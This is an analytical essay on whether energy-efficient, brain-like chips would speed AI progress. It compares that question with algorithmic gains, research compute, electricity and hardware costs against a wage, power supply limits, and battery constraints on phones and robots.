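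Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They nevertheless scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from the later stage, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That stage also uses computation, so the scores don't show that the improvement took no extra computation.

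Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two sources. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their results on 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

*k* measures how much a model gains from more computation, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms. Comparisons of larger and smaller models within three Meta families, each trained with one set of methods, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, so each year a developer needed only about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability.

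Leading models gained 0.55 points a year in total, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Algorithms therefore account for just over half of the progress, and more computation accounts for most of the rest. But *k* is estimated from only three families of models, and the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, depending on the family.

Other estimates differ for reasons that are partly understood. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, based on models up to 2023, and finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI measures how little computation a developer needs to match a capability that already exists, which is probably easier than reaching it first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models with the methods and data of different years. Their *Pretraining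 progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) credits better data with a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 and better model designs with a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is only about 1.9-fold a year. Their tests covered only the first stage of training and used a ten-millionth of the computation of a leading model.

Fourfold growth in computing and a sixfold gain from algorithms act together like 24-fold growth in computing. Against that combined pace, the gains from efficiency are worth much less time:

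| Gain in computing | Time saved, computing growth only | Time saved, algorithms included |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 20 days | 9 days |
| 1.3 | 2.3 months | 1 month |
| 10 | 20 months | 9 months |
| 33 | 30 months | 13 months |

A tenfold gain would be worth 11 months of progress with the threefold estimate for algorithms, and five months with MIRI's highest figure. Any one-off hardware improvement, whether from a new kind of transistor, memory or cooling, would likewise be worth only the time that ordinary progress takes to match it. Algorithms alone would match a tenfold improvement in about 15 months.

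Software improvements also save electricity. A method that needs a sixth of the computation uses about a sixth of the energy on the same chips, whereas chips become only about 30% more efficient each year. Better software will probably do more than a brain-like chip to increase what AI can do per joule.

Algorithmic progress itself depends on computing, which is a problem for this separation. Some methods help only in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. The Transformer needed 6 times less computation than the older design it replaced at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, 28 times less at 10<sup>17</sup>, and an estimated 91 times less at the scale of its first use in 2017. Some of what looks like better algorithms therefore comes from having more computing. Davidson (2026),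 in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to distort the companies' own measurements only a little, because they probably repeat them every few months and computing doesn't grow much in between.

Researchers also need computing to test ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

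labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing<sup>0.45</sup>

With the same researchers, 8% more computing would speed up software progress by about 3.5%, and ten times as much would make it 2.8 times as fast. If that is right, a large and lasting gain in computing would be worth considerably more than nine months, since it would raise the rate of progress as well as the level. However, the exponents are assumed, not measured. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used. The computing needed to develop the more demanding ones had doubled each year, but Barnett concluded that limits on computing alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically.

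None of this makes the effect large when money is the scarce resource. A 3.5% faster pace of software progress is small compared with the uncertainty about the pace itself.

### The electricity bill compared with a wage

Another way to judge efficiency is by the cost of running an AI that does a person's job. Cannell argued in *Brain efficiency* that the brain's efficiency matters a great deal for when human-level AI arrives, because people define that level by comparison with the brain. One reader replied that even $2,000 a year in electricity for each AI worker would be negligible.

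A machine that draws 10 kilowatts uses 500 times as much power as a brain. Its electricity costs 95 cents an hour at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, including 14% extra for cooling and losses. The machine would have to draw 76 kilowatts, or 3,800 times the brain's power, before its electricity cost as much as the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

But the dollar an hour leaves out nearly everything the machine costs. At Epoch AI's $8.5 million a year per megawatt, 10 kilowatts of IT capacity costs $9.70 an hour to own and run, which is more than the minimum wage. Renting it costs more again:

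| Cost of 10 kW of AI computing | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.95 |
| Owning and running it | $9.70 |
| Renting it at $12 billion a year per gigawatt | $14 |
| Renting GB200 chips on demand, May 2026 | $57 |

If the machine drew 20 watts, like the brain, and the hardware price stayed the same, owning and running it would cost around $7.50 an hour instead of $9.70. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker would care much more about the price of the chips, or whether the software could do the job, than about this saving.

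It's unclear whether 10 kilowatts is enough to match a person. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, it is more than enough. But if matching a brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a site full of Rubin chips running as efficiently as in training would need about 66 kilowatts. Each hour, the electricity would cost $5.50, still below the minimum wage, but the hardware would cost almost $60. At both ends of the range, the wage argument is right about electricity, but the hardware makes the machine expensive.

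But it can't show that there would be enough electricity for a very large number of such machines. A billion of them at 10 kilowatts each would need 10,000 GW, nearly three times the average output of all the world's power plants. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, also starts with how much energy AI would need to do a given amount of human work, instead of extending the current growth of data centers. It explores which assumptions would make energy a major constraint.

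### Reasons efficiency could come to matter more

A brain-like chip might also be cheap. Analog chips that store a model's parameters in their own circuits don't need separate high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for most of the component cost of today's AI chips. The next table shows how much computing a fixed budget would buy at a new site, compared with today, if servers and network equipment cost a tenth as much.

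| | Hardware at today's price | Hardware at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Today's efficiency | 1 | 2.6 |
| Ten times as efficient | 1.25 | 5.3 |

Cheap hardware helps far more than efficient hardware does. But once hardware is cheap, efficiency doubles the computing a budget buys instead of raising it by a quarter, because electricity, power equipment and cooling make up much more of the remaining cost. This is the best reason to hope for a large effect from brain-like chips. So far there's little sign that such chips will be cheap, since a large model would fill thousands of the ones built to date.

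Ordinary chips may be moving the same way more slowly. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year and computing per joule by 30%, each dollar's worth of chips will need 15% more power every year. After five years, electricity and the equipment for power and cooling would make up about 36% of a site's cost instead of 22%. The most computing that a fixed budget could buy through better efficiency would then rise from 1.3 times the current amount to nearly 1.6 times what it would otherwise buy. The trend is unsteady, though. Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar barely improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled. Judging by Foxconn's prices for Vera Rubin racks, a dollar's worth of the newest chips needs less power than before.

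Power could also become harder to get after 2030. Ostrovsky compares the 100 GW that US AI data centers might need by the end of the decade with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025, and notes that demand could grow well beyond that if AI transforms the economy. AI's power demand can't keep doubling for long. If it starts from about 50 GW in late 2026, about six more doublings would bring it in the early 2030s to as much power as the whole world now generates. A tenfold gain in efficiency would postpone that by a little over three years.

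Money would run short at about the same time. At Epoch AI's costs, 3,500 GW of data centers would take about $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's output. Epoch AI expects growth to become hard to sustain much earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing, and within a few years there may be little left to take. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the industry's spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year. Efficiency would bring a large gain only if power were scarce while chips and money were plentiful. It's plausible that power will be scarcer after 2030 than it is now, but less plausible that chips and money will be plentiful at the same time.

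The last argument is that the brain shows how wasteful today's methods are. Training a leading model takes about 34,000 times as much energy as running a brain for 20 years. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, it is possible to split that gap in two:

- A brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 20 years does about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 160 times fewer than a training run of 10<sup>26</sup>.
- It also does each operation with about 220 times less energy than a cluster of H100s running at 35% of its rated speed.

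The first factor is about learning, and only the second is about hardware. A program that learned with 160 times less computation could run on the chips companies already have. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, they would close that part of the gap in about three years. The split is very uncertain, since nearly all of the gap would be hardware if the brain runs at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, and nearly all of it would be learning at 10<sup>13</sup>. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain's initial wiring. Still, the argument is a better reason to look for new algorithms than to wait for new chips.

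### Phones and robots

A battery holds a fixed amount of energy, however much is spent on chips. A phone battery stores around 15 watt-hours, enough to run a human brain for 45 minutes or an H100 for a little over a minute. Heat is a second limit, because a phone that gives off more than a few watts for long becomes too hot to hold.

Reading memory takes much of the energy, and a phone can't spread each read over many users as a data center does. At about 5 picojoules per bit, a model with 3 billion 4-bit parameters needs at least 0.06 joules per token. At 20 tokens a second, that is 1.2 watts, which a phone can sustain for hours. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so at the same precision and speed it would need about 15 watts for the memory reads alone and would empty the battery in an hour. The model also wouldn't fit in a phone's memory, which is the other reason phones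 send difficult requests to a data center.

Robots have larger batteries, but they use most of the energy to move. If a humanoid robot had a 2 kilowatt-hour battery and its motors and sensors drew 400 watts, it could work for five hours with no computer drawing power.

| Computer on board | Power (watts) | Working time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 at its rated power | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| The same, ten times as efficient | 100 | 4.0 |
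| As much power as a brain | 20 | 4.8 |

A tenfold gain in efficiency would nearly triple the robot's working time, but would hardly change the cost of a data center. A robot can send its slower decisions to a data center over a radio link, but it can't wait for an answer while it is losing its balance, and the link may fail. Machines that stay plugged in, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, aren't limited by battery life.
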